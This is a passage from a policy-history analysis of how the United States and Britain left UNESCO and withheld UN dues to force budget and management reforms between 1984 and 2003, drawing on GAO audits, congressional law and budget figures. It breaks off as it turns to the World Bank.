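Britain tried to reform UNESCO from inside during 1984, through its paper to the board and its seat on the temporary committee. Margaret Thatcher's government gave notice late that year, and Britain left on 31 December 1985, dissatisfied with the progress of reform. It had paid less than 5% of the dues. Singapore, which paid roughly 0.1%, left on the same day and objected mainly to the size of its dues.

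Newell had predicted that other countries would leave once they saw that Washington meant to go, but he had advised against encouraging them. "We have no intention of destroying UNESCO," he wrote. West Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland, which had co-sponsored the American budget ceiling, all stayed.

### Had Washington said what it wanted?

The National Commission argued that the United States had neglected UNESCO for years and had then left without warning. It relied mostly on the government's own statements. In February 1983 the State Department told Congress that UNESCO programmes generally served American interests well. In July an official assured the commission that the department's policy review was not preparation for withdrawal. In November the US ambassador, Jean Gerard, said Americans could "take pride" in many of the General Conference's results, and five weeks later Shultz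 gave notice of withdrawal.

The commission also complained that American delegations had included too many people chosen as a reward for political services and too few specialists. In 1983 the State Department had tried to end the commission's funding. GAO, which had less at stake, found in a separate review that US officials had pressed UN agencies to restrain their budgets but had offered few specific ways to do it. It thought American proposals would do better if officials took them to the director-general informally, before he drafted the budget.

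The allies knew exactly what Washington wanted on the budget, though. Three months before the notice, four of them had signed a resolution that gave the figure to the nearest $100,000. Newell also wrote that he had met M'Bow five times to discuss American concerns.

The commission had a better case on politics and management. Newell's July letter supplied the missing detail, but by then the year was more than half over and the temporary committee had already started work. Britain, which had not yet threatened to leave, had submitted its own list two months earlier.

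It is unclear whether an earlier list would have saved American membership. The commission thought that a credible threat, with adequate public notice, might have produced constructive change. The British case casts some doubt on this. Britain set out its proposals nineteen months before it left, and its notice year included a General Conference, yet the government still judged the reforms inadequate. But Britain's dues were less than a fifth of America's, so its experience is a much weaker test of what an American threat could have achieved.

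### Why a quarter of the dues bought so little

The formula for exit threats compares the money the other members expect to lose with *V*, the value they put on the disputed policy. The United States owed UNESCO $43.1 million a year. At the ILO, the other members had replaced about 15% of the American money with voluntary contributions. If UNESCO's members did the same, the loss would be about $36.6 million a year, a fifth of the regular budget.

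A narrow estimate of *V* is $8.8 million a year, the sum of two amounts. The National Commission calculated that the programmes the State Department considered highly politicized took about 1% of the budget, or $1.9 million a year. The budget the conference adopted exceeded the American ceiling by $6.9 million a year. On this estimate, the other members should have given way once they thought the chance of an American exit was above 24%. By the summer of 1984 most of them must have thought it was far higher.

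One reason the other members held out is that the state might have left even if they had agreed to its demands. The formula includes only the chance that it will leave if they refuse, but their reason to concede depends on how much conceding would lower that chance. According to the commission, Newell had indicated there was "no conceivable way" for UNESCO to make the necessary changes. If the other members put the chance of exit at 90% after a refusal and 80% after a concession, conceding would have saved them an expected $3.7 million a year, less than half of what it cost.

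Earlier departures had given UNESCO little practice in making concessions. When South Africa gave notice in 1955 over UNESCO's publications on race, the board denied any interference and asked it to reconsider. Portugal left at the end of 1972 over resolutions about its colonies. It came back in September 1974 because a revolution had overthrown its dictatorship a few months earlier.

The governments that cast the votes also each bore little of the loss. The $36.6 million came to about $230,000 for each of the 160 remaining members, and they would feel it as smaller programmes rather than higher dues. They might also reduce the loss by letting UNESCO keep their shares of the currency surplus, as the board asked members to do in February 1985. If every country except the United States had agreed, UNESCO would have kept about $60 million, more than a year of American dues.

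The $8.8 million also leaves out the Western demand that mattered most to the majority, protection for the minority. Granting it would have required African, Asian, Arab and Latin American states to give up some of the voting power they had gained since 1960, and they had rarely had much other power in the organization. Estimates of programme costs cannot measure how much that power was worth to them.

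The year's results match the division between the two kinds of drift fairly closely. M'Bow could change how the secretariat was run on his own authority, and within nine months he had appointed a deputy and delegated junior appointments, though he kept control of senior ones. The board could ask for a flat budget, and did so after the main donors had negotiated the base together. Changing the resolutions, the information order or the voting rules would have required the majority to act against its own preferences, and the body in which it voted did not meet that year. M'Bow's term ran until 1987.

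## What UNESCO changed after the departures, 1985–2003

The United States, Britain and Singapore had together paid a little under 30% of UNESCO's dues, and the remaining members did not replace the money. GAO's *UNESCO* (1992), a follow-up to the 1984 audit, calculated that the regular budget for 1986–87 shrank by 14.3% a year after adjusting for inflation and exchange rates. That is about 27% over the two years from the previous budget, so UNESCO cut its budget by nearly as much as it had lost in dues.

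Staff bore much of the cut. UNESCO officials told GAO that they had frozen salaries from 1985 to 1990, and the number of regular staff fell by 19% between 1984 and 1991, to 2,697. More than 800 posts were vacant or frozen by June 1990, according to Physics Today's *Bush Administration Dashes Hopes for US Rejoining UNESCO—for Now*. The programme budget kept shrinking, from $190.8 million in 1986–87 to $177.6 million in 1990–91, before adjusting for inflation. Japan had become the largest contributor, paying 16% of the dues.

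In November 1991 UNESCO's comptroller calculated that the organization owed Washington $59,854, after subtracting unpaid 1984 dues and some smaller charges from the American share of the currency surplus and an old cash advance. The calculation left out the disputed 1985 dues, and the State Department still contested several of the charges.

### M'Bow's last years and Mayor's election

In 1985 Secretary of State Shultz created the US Reform Observation Panel for UNESCO to report on and encourage reform. Feulner, a former panel member and president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank critical of UNESCO, described the panel's findings to the Senate in April 1989 in *Searching for Reforms at UNESCO*. At the end of 1985 the panel found that UNESCO had taken no major step that would justify reconsidering the withdrawal, and it saw no significant reform in 1986. It also warned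 that a new director-general alone would not be enough.

UNESCO made a few technical changes while M'Bow was in office. Conahan (1992), testifying to Congress for GAO in *UNESCO*, dated four of them to 1986. UNESCO adopted a constant exchange rate for its budgets, explained inflation more clearly, issued new planning rules and began evaluating the effects of its programmes. The budget changes addressed a specific American complaint. The secretariat had put programme increases in the currency section of the 1984–85 budget, where members were unlikely to notice them. None of the four changes reduced M'Bow's control over the staff.

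In November 1987 the General Conference elected as director-general Federico Mayor, a Spanish biochemist who had been M'Bow's deputy in the early 1980s. GAO found that very little management reform had occurred before his election. The American panel disbanded in 1988, having set three conditions for reconsidering membership. UNESCO would have to reform its finances and give the main contributors influence over the budget process in proportion to their support. It would need a professional secretariat free of favouritism. It would also have to end politically motivated programmes, including aid to national liberation movements and every attempt at a new information order.

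### The information order fades

McHugh (2003) pointed out in *UNESCO Membership*, a briefing for Congress, that UNESCO never adopted the press controls Western publishers had feared. It therefore had mostly language to abandon. Its draft plan for 1990–95 still recognized "the legitimacy of the call" for a new order, which alarmed Feulner.

By then the majority had lost its most powerful supporter, the Soviet Union. In October 1988 Eduard Shevardnadze became the first Soviet minister to appear at a UNESCO meeting and endorsed the reforms the United States had demanded, according to the Los Angeles Times editorial *It's Time to Rejoin UNESCO*. He also blamed his own country for the ideological excesses that had damaged UNESCO. A year later the General Conference adopted a communications programme committed to the free flow of information.

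The State Department was unconvinced. The Los Angeles Times' *Baker Rules Out Return to Politicized UNESCO* reported that in April 1990 the department called the information order "alive and well", and that Secretary of State James Baker complained that Mayor now spoke of balancing press freedom against governments' wish to control the news. Ten years later the department listed press freedom among the goals it shared with UNESCO.

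### Washington and London decline to return

Baker made this complaint in a report to Congress, written mainly by John Bolton, then the assistant secretary for international organizations. The report concluded that it was too early to discuss membership. Bolton wrote that Mayor had reassigned only a few senior officials, leaving M'Bow's secretariat "basically intact". In February 1990 Mayor had told American officials that he would cut the secretariat by 30%, or about 700 jobs. He then announced 33 new posts, mostly senior ones and none open to outside competition.

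Two panels that Mayor had appointed, led by Knut Hammarskjöld of Sweden and Peter Wilenski of Australia, agreed that UNESCO had a leadership crisis. Mayor called Bolton's report biased and politically motivated.

The State Department wrote that the "need for budget restraint" continued and that UNESCO had made no progress toward a budget process that gave adequate weight to the major donors' views. *Not the Time for the United States To Rejoin UNESCO* (Schaefer 2001), a Heritage Foundation paper, quotes these findings.

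The complaint about donors accurately described the rules, which still gave each member one vote, but in practice the donors had gained influence. The conference had outvoted the United States on the budget in 1983, but it adopted each of the four budgets from 1986–87 to 1992–93 by consensus. Delegates from several large donors told GAO that the conference and the board had generally dealt with their concerns, especially since 1987. In 1989 the conference refused the secretariat's request for a 2.5% increase.

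The complaint about budget restraint was weaker. GAO found that budgets since 1988 had generally met the State Department's own standard, which allowed no net growth in programmes. The total budget still grew by 0.6% a year after inflation, because salaries rose faster than prices once the freeze ended.

Britain had decided against rejoining a month earlier, on milder grounds. The Foreign Affairs Committee of the House of Commons was impressed by Mayor and thought Britain should return within a year if he delivered. Tim Sainsbury, a Foreign Office minister, was less sure. Mayor's plan cut the number of programmes from 52 to 18 but raised the number of subprogrammes from 147 to 182, many of them old ones under new names.

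### What the auditors found in 1992

GAO had no authority to audit UNESCO, but UNESCO invited it to do so. Between August 1991 and February 1992, GAO staff interviewed about 200 employees and tested the records, with full access to files. They did not assess the quality of the programmes or whether they were politically biased.

The board had improved most clearly. It had studied personnel policy, financial regulations and field offices in detail, and each study led to new rules or orders to the director-general. In 1990 it began following up the external auditor's recommendations. Of the eighteen in the latest report, the secretariat had carried out ten, found alternatives for three, was working on three and had rejected two. Some of the ten dated from 1983 or 1985. In 1991 the board set up a group of twelve financial experts, after rejecting similar proposals three times since 1984.

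Mayor had also given up much of the control over staff that M'Bow had kept for himself. GAO examined 104 recent decisions on appointments, transfers and budget changes, and found that officials below Mayor had made 102 of them.

GAO also resolved Sainsbury's concern about whether UNESCO had cut its work or merely relabelled it. The auditors used a computer to compare spending on individual activities and found that the number of activities had fallen by about a third, from 2,041 in 1988–89 to 1,354 in 1990–91.

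UNESCO also changed how it appraised staff. Mayor had written that under the old system indulgence was the rule and truth the exception. From November 1990 supervisors had to grade staff from A to E on their work. By October 1991 they had graded 631 people. Four had received an E, and UNESCO had dismissed three of them. Supervisors still gave 71% an A or a B, which the deputy director-general for management thought too generous.

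UNESCO's evaluation procedures had improved more than the evaluations themselves. The central evaluation unit had grown and had new guidelines, but UNESCO had evaluated the effects of only 8% of its activities since 1986. One evaluator spent two weeks judging twelve years of work by a regional research centre. Another relied on a questionnaire sent to 44 governments, of which 19 gave usable answers, all favourable.

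UNESCO's main failure was in controlling its use of consultants and temporary staff. New rules from November 1990 limited consultants to 180 days and required the personnel bureau to enforce the limit by computer. The bureau's records lacked 316 of the next 755 consultant contracts, and GAO found 28 that exceeded the limit, the longest for 720 days. An interim director said he had awarded extra contracts to make up for low consulting fees. UNESCO still had 73% of its staff in Paris, about the same share as in 1984.

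GAO's *UNESCO* (1993) reported that within eight months UNESCO had carried out, or nearly carried out, eight of GAO's twelve recommendations, including a single database for temporary staff and a checklist for hiring them. UNESCO had also approved promotion by merit. It had barely begun moving work out of Paris, and GAO later closed one of its recommendations on this as not implemented because of budget constraints.

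The audits, Conahan's testimony and the later record give these dates for the main changes. The United States left at the end of 1984.

| Change | Date | Years after the US exit |
|---|---|---|
| Regular budget about 27% smaller in real terms | 1986 | 1 |
| Constant exchange rate and clearer inflation figures | 1986 | 1 |
| New director-general | November 1987 | 3 |
| Board begins detailed studies of the secretariat | 1987 | 3 |
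| Managers gain power over hiring and budgets | 1987 | 3 |
| Communications programme based on free flow | 1989 | 5 |
| Appraisal based on job performance | November 1990 | 6 |
| Board's group of financial experts | 1991 | 7 |
| Promotion by merit approved | 1993 | 8 |

### Reform slips, and Matsuura starts again

In June 1993 the State Department recommended that the United States rejoin at the General Conference of October 1995. In November 1995 President Clinton wrote to Mayor that UNESCO had made great progress on the issues that led to the withdrawal, but that the United States could not rejoin for now because of the budget. Republicans, most of whom opposed membership, controlled Congress.

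Some of the reforms then failed. A 1998 Canadian audit found that about 40% of appointments and promotions broke UNESCO's own rules on fair competition. In his last months in office in 1999, Mayor approved 71 promotions and 27 appointments that broke the same rules, at an estimated cost of $11.8 million over two years. These figures come from Schaefer, who was arguing against membership, but GAO's *Status of Reforms and Budgets* (2003) confirms the general picture, citing UNESCO's own auditors and senior officials on broken hiring rules and weak financial controls in the late 1990s. The merit system that GAO had counted as progress in 1993 evidently did not constrain the director-general.

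Clinton's letter may have contributed, since it told UNESCO that reform alone would not bring the Americans back. A simpler explanation is that the deputy director-general who had managed the reforms retired in April 1993. The available evidence doesn't settle the question.

Koïchiro Matsuura, a Japanese diplomat, became director-general in November 1999. He suspended promotions Mayor had made late in his term, and some staff went on hunger strike. By May 2001, according to the State Department, he had abolished half the divisions and half the senior posts, cut total staff by 25% and filled the top management posts through open competition. The department had favored rejoining UNESCO since 1993, so it was not a neutral source.

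GAO was more cautious in March 2003, judging that the reforms were in their "early phases" and would succeed only with sustained effort, since UNESCO still had to introduce a new appraisal system and close more field offices. The regular budget had stayed at $544 million for six years. Adjusted for inflation, the 2000–01 budget almost equaled that of 1984–85, which would mean that the cuts of the 1980s had not lasted. But the 1992 audit also adjusted for exchange rates, so the two comparisons may not be equivalent. With the Americans about to return, Matsuura was considering budgets of up to $610 million.

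### Why Britain and the United States came back

In 1990 the Commons committee suggested waiting one year before rejoining, but Britain did not rejoin until 1997. Robin Cook, foreign secretary in the new Labour government, announced the decision that May, the month the government took office. The reasons McHugh records are that UNESCO was very important and that Britain, with its wide international links, should belong to it. The change of government explains the timing better than any reform at UNESCO does, especially since the Canadian audit a year later was so critical.

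The United States also had more than one motive for returning. President Bush announced the return on 12 September 2002, in the speech in which he asked the UN General Assembly for support against Iraq, and said that UNESCO had reformed. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas accept that the reforms mattered, but add that Washington also saw rejoining as part of a wider effort to win support for the Iraq war and the "war on terror".

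The reforms alone can't explain why the United States rejoined when it did, on 1 October 2003. The department had thought them sufficient in 1993, and GAO thought them incomplete six months before the return. In Congress, the House voted 279 to 145 against an amendment to remove the money, but the Senate Appropriations Committee deleted the $71.4 million request because it did not consider UNESCO reformed.

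### What made UNESCO change

The loss of money shrank UNESCO's budget and staff within a year or so, but it did much less to change how M'Bow ran the secretariat. He kept his powers through the two hardest years, while his staff had their salaries frozen.

The change of director-general fits the timing of the management reforms much better. It is harder to say how far the departures caused that change. The State Department wrote in 1990 that the departures had spurred some reforms, chiefly Mayor's election, and in 1992 it claimed that American insistence on real change had been a significant factor. But M'Bow had already served thirteen years, and neither the United States nor Britain could vote in the 1987 election.

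The Western members that stayed could still vote. Schaefer lists Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Switzerland and West Germany as countries that threatened to leave after the United States did. Excluding Switzerland, these countries paid about 36% of the dues in 1990–91, more than the departed states had paid. Their threats were believable because the United States had just carried out its own. The American exit may therefore have had its largest effect indirectly, by raising *p*, the chance that a threat was serious, for other members.

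This would also help explain the budgets adopted by consensus. But leaving was probably not needed to prevent later budget growth. The budget of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which the United States had not left, grew by 0.7% a year in real terms from 1988 to 1993, almost the same rate as UNESCO's, and the ILO's shrank by 1% a year. UNESCO differed in having a single large cut in 1986–87.

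The end of the Cold War came too late to explain that cut or Mayor's election, but it best explains the retreat from the information order. Soviet policy changed a year before the conference did, and no budget cut had changed the majority's position on the subject. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write that exit alone rarely triggers deep changes in an organization. UNESCO's record is consistent with that, and even the changes that one new director-general made had to be repeated by another.

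### What the absent states gave up

The United States missed nine regular sessions of the General Conference, which adopted nine budgets and elected a director-general three times. Britain missed five sessions. Bolton argued in 1990 that Washington lost nothing by its absence, because it had more leverage as a "sought-after non-member" than as one vote among 161 others.

He had a point at the time. Mayor visited the United States and Britain so often that, according to *Le Monde*, some staff from developing countries accused him of "wooing the Anglo-Saxons". UNESCO also opened its files to US government auditors, although the United States was no longer a member, and followed much of their advice. But this leverage depended on the idea that reform would bring the Americans back, and that was hard to believe after 1995.

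Staying out of UNESCO saved money. Membership would have cost about $50 million a year, while the United States gave UNESCO about $4 million over 1990–91, mostly for science. The National Academy of Sciences had warned in 1984 that no single body could replace UNESCO's scientific work. The United States kept observers in Paris, but they had no vote, and GAO noted in 2003 that the observer at the time lacked an ambassador's authority to shape and convey American priorities.

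When the United States returned, it had to campaign for a seat on the Executive Board, which it won on 10 October 2003. It paid 22% of the dues instead of 25%. It still had one vote in the General Conference and no special weight in budget decisions, although its own panel had made influence for major donors a condition for reconsidering membership.

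## Budget ceilings and unpaid dues at the United Nations, 1985–2001

The United States left UNESCO but stayed in the United Nations itself, where it tried to gain control through money. It and other large contributors pressed for ceilings on the regular budget. The United States also refused to pay part of its dues, and from 1985 Congress set conditions in law that the other members had to meet before the country would pay in full.

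### How the two ceilings work

At 3% inflation, a $100 million budget with zero real growth rises to $134 million after ten years and keeps its purchasing power. With zero nominal growth, it stays at $100 million and loses about 26% of its purchasing power.

Zero real growth depends on a forecast, because members approve a budget before they know what inflation will be. Suppose the secretariat assumes 4% inflation every year and prices rise by only 3%. If nobody corrects the error, a $100 million budget reaches $148 million after ten years and buys 10% more than it did at the start, although the secretariat presented every budget as having no real growth.

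Exchange rates matter in the same way. An agency in Geneva might collect its $100 million in dollars and spend 60% of it in Swiss francs. If the dollar then loses a tenth of its value against the franc, the same work costs $106.7 million. Under zero real growth members normally add the difference, but under zero nominal growth the agency has to cut something.

At the UN, the secretary-general's staff prepare these estimates. The Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, a small expert body, reviews them, and the General Assembly's Fifth Committee, which includes every member state, negotiates the result. Other agencies have their own methods, and the UN's Joint Inspection Unit (2024) found that budgeting practices have grown more diverse. The staff who benefit from a generous forecast usually make the first one, as UNESCO's staff did when they changed the exchange rate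 for the 1984–85 budget. Zero nominal growth needs no forecast, so a member can check it by comparing two budget totals. That probably helps explain its appeal to governments that distrusted the secretariats' calculations.

### The Geneva Group

Each specialized agency sets its own budget, so a ceiling agreed at the UN in New York doesn't bind the ILO or the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Large contributors coordinate across the agencies through the Geneva Group, which negotiated the base for UNESCO's budget in 1984. The United States and Britain started the group in 1964, when newly independent states were joining the UN quickly, and they still chair it together. A full member must pay more than 1% of the UN's regular budget.

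Senior officials from the members' capitals meet twice a year, and diplomats posted to the agencies' host cities meet more often. Secretariats routinely brief these local groups on documents before releasing them, which lets the main contributors object while the staff can still change the figures. The governments can then defend the same ceiling in each agency.

Nine of the ten largest contributors in 2001 belong to the group today. Those nine paid about 75% of the UN's regular budget that year but had nine of the 189 votes. Their influence depended on the secretariats' need for their money and on other members' reluctance to approve budgets that the largest contributors might not fund. The group works in private, so its effect is hard to separate from that of American pressure alone, but the nearly flat budgets at UNESCO, the ILO and the FAO between 1988 and 1993 are consistent with a common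 position.

### Congress asks for weighted votes

In 1985 Senator Nancy Kassebaum, a Kansas Republican, proposed cutting the American share of UN budgets, and the Senate agreed by 71 votes to 13, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The United Nations Continues to Duck Needed Reforms*. The final provision, known as the Kassebaum-Solomon amendment after her and Representative Gerald Solomon, became section 143 of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 99-93* (1985), which took effect in August.

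Congress declared that the UN and its agencies had "not paid sufficient attention" to the views of their main contributors. It told the secretary of state to seek voting rights on budget matters in proportion to what each member paid. Until an organization granted those rights, the United States would pay no more than 20% of its budget. The American share at the UN was 25%, so the United States would withhold a fifth of its dues.

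The secretariat could not grant the demand for weighted votes, because that would have meant amending the UN Charter, which takes two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The majority had strong reason to refuse, since the change would have given control of the budget to a handful of governments. By 2001 ten members paid 77.7% of the budget, according to *U.N. System Funding* (Bite, 2001), a briefing for Congress.

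The cap applied from US fiscal year 1987, which began in October 1986. This gave the other members a little over a year to respond, much like the notice period before a withdrawal.

### The 1986 cash crisis and resolution 41/213

In December 1985, four months after the law, the General Assembly created a group of eighteen experts to review the UN's administration and finances. Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar told its first meeting, on 25 February 1986, that the UN's cumulative deficit would probably reach $250 million that year (*Secretary-General warns of deficit reaching $250 million in 1986*, 1986). Members had been withholding money and paying late for years. The new cap had not caused the deficit, because it would not apply for another seven months.

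The Group of 18, as diplomats called it, met 67 times between February and August, according to the Heritage Foundation's *United Nations Reform*. It recommended cutting regular posts by 15% within three years, and posts in the two ranks directly below the secretary-general by 25%. On 19 December 1986 the General Assembly adopted most of its proposals in resolution 41/213, without a vote.

The text changed the budget process so that the Assembly would decide on an outline before the staff drafted the detailed budget. In the year before each two-year budget, the secretary-general would send members this outline, with a provisional total, the priorities, the rate of real growth and the size of a contingency fund. The text is reprinted in *Selected Resolutions Concerning the Review of the Efficiency* (1987), a document of ECLAC, the UN's commission for Latin America and the Caribbean.

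The contingency fund limited what the Assembly could add after approving a budget. The cost of any new work had to fit within the fund. If it did not, the secretariat had to take money from low-priority work, change existing activities or put off the new work until a later budget. The limit had a large gap because extra costs from inflation, exchange rates, and peace and security remained outside the fund, under the old procedures.

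The members agreed that the Committee for Programme and Co-ordination, which examined the outline, should keep deciding by consensus and that the Fifth Committee should seek the "broadest possible agreement". The UN's legal counsel advised that neither provision affected the rule of one vote per country, so the majority could still legally outvote the main contributors. It chose not to, and Bite reports that members had adopted every budget since 1988 by consensus.

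Consensus let the United States hold up a budget total it thought too high but, unlike weighted voting, it equally let a small state hold up a cut in a programme it valued. Members also softened the staff cuts by calling the percentages "targets" and asking the secretary-general to apply them flexibly to avoid harming programmes.

The timing suggests that actual and threatened losses of money produced the agreement. The UN's own 1987 progress report described how members settled their differences after a crisis that "threatened the very viability of the Organization". It also mentioned a general wish for reform at the UN's fortieth anniversary, but members had often wished for reform before without changing how they made the budget.

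### Paying in exchange for reforms

The 1986 agreement did not end the American arrears. *United Nations*, a GAO report, put the American debt on 1 January 1999 at $1,294 million by the UN's count. The US government was refusing to pay $472 million of that for reasons of law or policy. Other members had made a substantial concession and the United States still had not paid in full, which gave them less reason to concede again.

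In 1993 and 1994 Congress withheld dues for a narrower purpose. Richard Thornburgh, the American former head of UN administration, reported mismanagement and fraud in March 1993 and recommended an inspector general. Congress withheld 10% of the US contribution to the regular budget until the UN appointed one. In July 1994 the General Assembly created the Office of Internal Oversight Services, which had delivered six annual reports by 2000. The condition was specific and easy to meet and check, and no group of members stood to lose much from it.

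In 1994, Congress also capped US payments for peacekeeping at 25% of the total cost, starting in October 1995, although the UN was charging the United States over 30%. The UN kept billing the full amount and counted the unpaid part as arrears.

The Charter limits this tactic. Under Article 19, a member that owes more than its dues for the two preceding years loses its vote in the General Assembly. American dues fell as peacekeeping shrank in the late 1990s, which lowered the debt that would trigger the penalty. GAO found that the United States came close to losing its vote at the start of 1999, although its arrears were about the same as in earlier years.

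Senators Jesse Helms, a Republican critic of the UN, and Joseph Biden, a Democrat, negotiated a settlement. A dispute over abortion delayed it, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.N. Funding, Payment of Arrears and Linkage to Reform* recorded in 1998. The Senate approved it by 98 votes to 1, according to a U.S. Senate (2000) hearing, and Congress enacted it in November 1999 in the *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2000*. The law offered, in three instalments, $819 million in cash and the cancellation of $107 million that the UN owed the United States. Bite describes the conditions and what had happened by November 2001.

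| Instalment | Main conditions | Result by November 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | The UN had not taxed Americans, created a standing army or taken control of US national parks, among other things | Paid in December 1999 |
| $475 million, plus the $107 million credit | A ceiling of 22% on any member's share of the regular budget and 25% for peacekeeping; a separate account for disputed debts | Released in October 2001, after Congress relaxed the peacekeeping condition |
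| $244 million | A 22% ceiling and flat 2000–01 budgets at the ILO, WHO and FAO; inspectors general; regular evaluation and an end to unneeded programmes | Not paid |

The UN had done none of the things on the list, so it earned the first instalment without changing anything. That payment kept the United States from losing its vote in 2000. The second instalment required other governments to pay more. In December 2000 the General Assembly cut the American share of the regular budget from 25% to 22%, and its peacekeeping share from about 30.4% to 28.14%, with further cuts to follow. Many governments had already fixed their budgets for 2001, so Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, offered about $34 million to cover that year's gap in the regular budget.

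After that year the other members had to pay the $34 million themselves. The American peacekeeping request for 2002 implies a total bill of roughly $3 billion, so a drop of three points in the American share would shift about $90 million more a year to them. On these figures the $582 million covered less than five years of the extra cost, and the UN regarded most of it as already due. But the United States had been refusing to pay its full peacekeeping share since late 1995, so some of what the other members gave up was money they had not been receiving.

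The United States also made concessions. In January 2001, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright waived two conditions, the account for disputed debts and a later demand for a 20% ceiling. In February the Senate voted 99 to 0 to accept a peacekeeping share of 28.15% instead of 25%. The House did not agree until 24 September, when the government wanted allies against terrorism, a reason supporters gave in the Congressional Record. The attacks of 11 September explain the timing of the payment better than any further UN reform does.

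By April 2003, $712 million had been credited toward the American debt to the UN (Congressional Research Service, 2003). The two sides had never agreed on how much was owed, and CBS News reported that the UN believed about $500 million would remain unpaid even after all $926 million was credited. The American share of peacekeeping costs never fell to 25% and began to rise again in 2010, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Time for a New Helms-Biden Agreement to Reform the United Nations*. Since 2017 the United States has again refused to pay more than 25%, which added to the arrears that led to the cuts of 2025 and 2026.

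### What happened to the UN's size

The regular budget stopped growing. The table compares the totals in Bite's briefing with what zero real growth would have allowed, assuming costs rose by 2.5% a year.

| Two-year budget | Actual total | Total under zero real growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–95 | $2.632 billion | $2.632 billion |
| 1996–97 | $2.608 billion | $2.765 billion |
| 1998–99 | $2.532 billion | $2.905 billion |
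| 2000–01 | $2.536 billion | $3.052 billion |

On that assumption, the UN could buy about 17% less in 2000–01 than six years earlier. The actual loss was probably smaller, because the dollar strengthened in the late 1990s and made the Geneva and Vienna offices cheaper to run.

Congress had made part of the American payment depend on the UN keeping to these totals. US law set the limit for 1998–99 at $2.533 billion, and the UN stayed within it. The members had themselves approved a figure close to this limit, so the law's main effect was to discourage them from adding money later.

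The secretariat also shrank, from about 12,000 staff in 1985 to fewer than 9,000 in 2001. This reduction of more than a quarter exceeded the Group of 18's target, but it took sixteen years instead of three, and some of the posts may have moved to voluntary funds. Kofi Annan, who became secretary-general in 1997, proposed that year to abolish 1,000 posts. He kept an American, Joseph Connor, formerly of the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, in charge of management.

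Neither ceiling applied to the cost of peacekeeping. For 2002 the US government requested $844 million for peacekeeping and $266 million for the regular budget. The Security Council, where the United States has a veto, decides whether to send peacekeepers.

### Less control over direction

Ceilings did much less to change what the UN worked on. A limit on the total requires the secretariat to spend less, but members still have to agree on what to stop. The 1986 rule made new mandates compete for money, which probably slowed their growth, but it did not end old ones. In 1999 Congress asked for a procedure to close programmes that were no longer needed, but in 2006 the secretariat counted more than 9,000 mandates.

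Congress tried to influence particular activities by refusing to pay for them. From 1980 it withheld the American share of funding for the UN's unit on Palestinian rights and for projects that benefited the PLO. The 1985 law extended this to a campaign against racism, any UN body or conference carrying out the 1975 resolution that called Zionism a form of racism, and a $73.5 million conference centre in Addis Ababa. This kind of withholding registers an objection but does not stop the activity, because the Assembly has already approved the spending and the shortfall falls on the UN's general funds instead of the disputed programme. The Assembly revoked the Zionism resolution in 1991, but by then the Soviet bloc that had voted for it had broken up.

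The settlement of December 2000 did not win the United States more votes either. Five months later, other members voted it off the UN Commission on Human Rights. The House responded by making the third instalment of US arrears depend on the United States regaining its seat.

The Heritage Foundation argued in 2022 that financial leverage works when the United States ties it to a specific objective and negotiates with other governments. The inspector general and the 22% share support this. But neither required the majority to abandon a policy it cared about, since governments could accept an auditor or a somewhat larger bill and go on voting as before.

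### What the pressure cost

One objection is that ceilings cut good and bad programmes alike. This happens partly because members decide the budget by consensus and every programme has some member willing to defend it, so freezing the total and leaving vacancies unfilled is easier than closing anything. ISHR's *Budget Battles at the UN* (2025) argues that zero growth still hinders the funding of the UN's human rights work. ISHR campaigns for human rights and so has an interest in that budget, but any field that members want to expand faces the same difficulty, because the money has to come from a programme that somebody else supports.

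The legal objection to withholding is stronger. Article 17 of the Charter obliges members to pay the share the Assembly assigns them. The United States had joined the consensus on resolution 41/213, in which members reaffirmed their duty to pay "promptly and in full" and called the effect of withholding detrimental. The American defence goes back to the 1960s, when the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for peacekeeping missions they considered illegal. The United States tried to have Article 19 applied to them but gave up in 1965, and its ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, said that it reserved the right to make the same kind of exception. That argument is about fairness between members and doesn't make the dues optional. If each member paid only part of the budget, according to its own view of the programmes, the UN would hardly have a common budget.

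Withholding dues also hurt governments that were not its target. The UN pays governments for the troops they lend it, and when it is short of cash it pays them late. Senator Richard Lugar, a Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, pointed out that most of the peacekeeping money went to American allies, who were supplying the soldiers because the United States was reluctant to send its own.

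Budget ceilings and withheld dues applied only to assessed contributions, so a secretariat with a frozen regular budget could seek voluntary contributions instead. By 2001, more than half of the UN system's income was voluntary.

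## Donors and campaigners force new rules on the World Bank, 1983–1994

Budget ceilings at the UN gave the main contributors a smaller organization but little influence over its work. At the World Bank, American legislators used US funding as leverage to obtain specific rules. Between 1983 and 1994, they and a small group of environmental campaigners pressed the Bank to study the environmental effects of projects before lending, publish more information and accept investigation by an independent panel.

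### Why one committee could set terms

The Bank has two main arms that lend to governments. The International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD) raises money by selling bonds and lends mostly to middle-income countries, so it rarely has to ask members for more money. The International Development Association (IDA) lends to the poorest countries on such easy terms that repayments cannot finance enough new loans. Donors therefore refill it in negotiated rounds called replenishments, usually every three years. The Congressional Research Service (2002) drew the same contrast, calling the funding of the market-based arms "quasi-permanent".

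After American negotiators pledge money to IDA, Congress has to pass a law authorizing the contribution and then approve the money each year. The authorizing bill went first to a subcommittee of the House Banking Committee, whose chair could delay it, shorten it or attach conditions. Many conservatives disliked foreign aid, so the Bank needed the votes of liberals, who were the members most likely to object to Bank projects that flooded villages and cleared forests.

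The same president, staff and executive directors run IDA and the IBRD, so a rule that Congress obtained in return for IDA money also applied to IBRD loans, although the IBRD needed nothing from Congress that year. American representatives could not get the same result at the board, because the United States held less than a fifth of the votes and could not stop a loan alone.

Congress also had to influence the US executive branch, and *Congress Underestimated* (Daugirdas 2017) examines how it did so. In the law professor Daniel Abebe's summary of the argument, Congress threatened to cut the Bank's funding and issued specific voting instructions, which forced presidents at least to embrace its preferences.

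### From Rondônia to the Pelosi amendment

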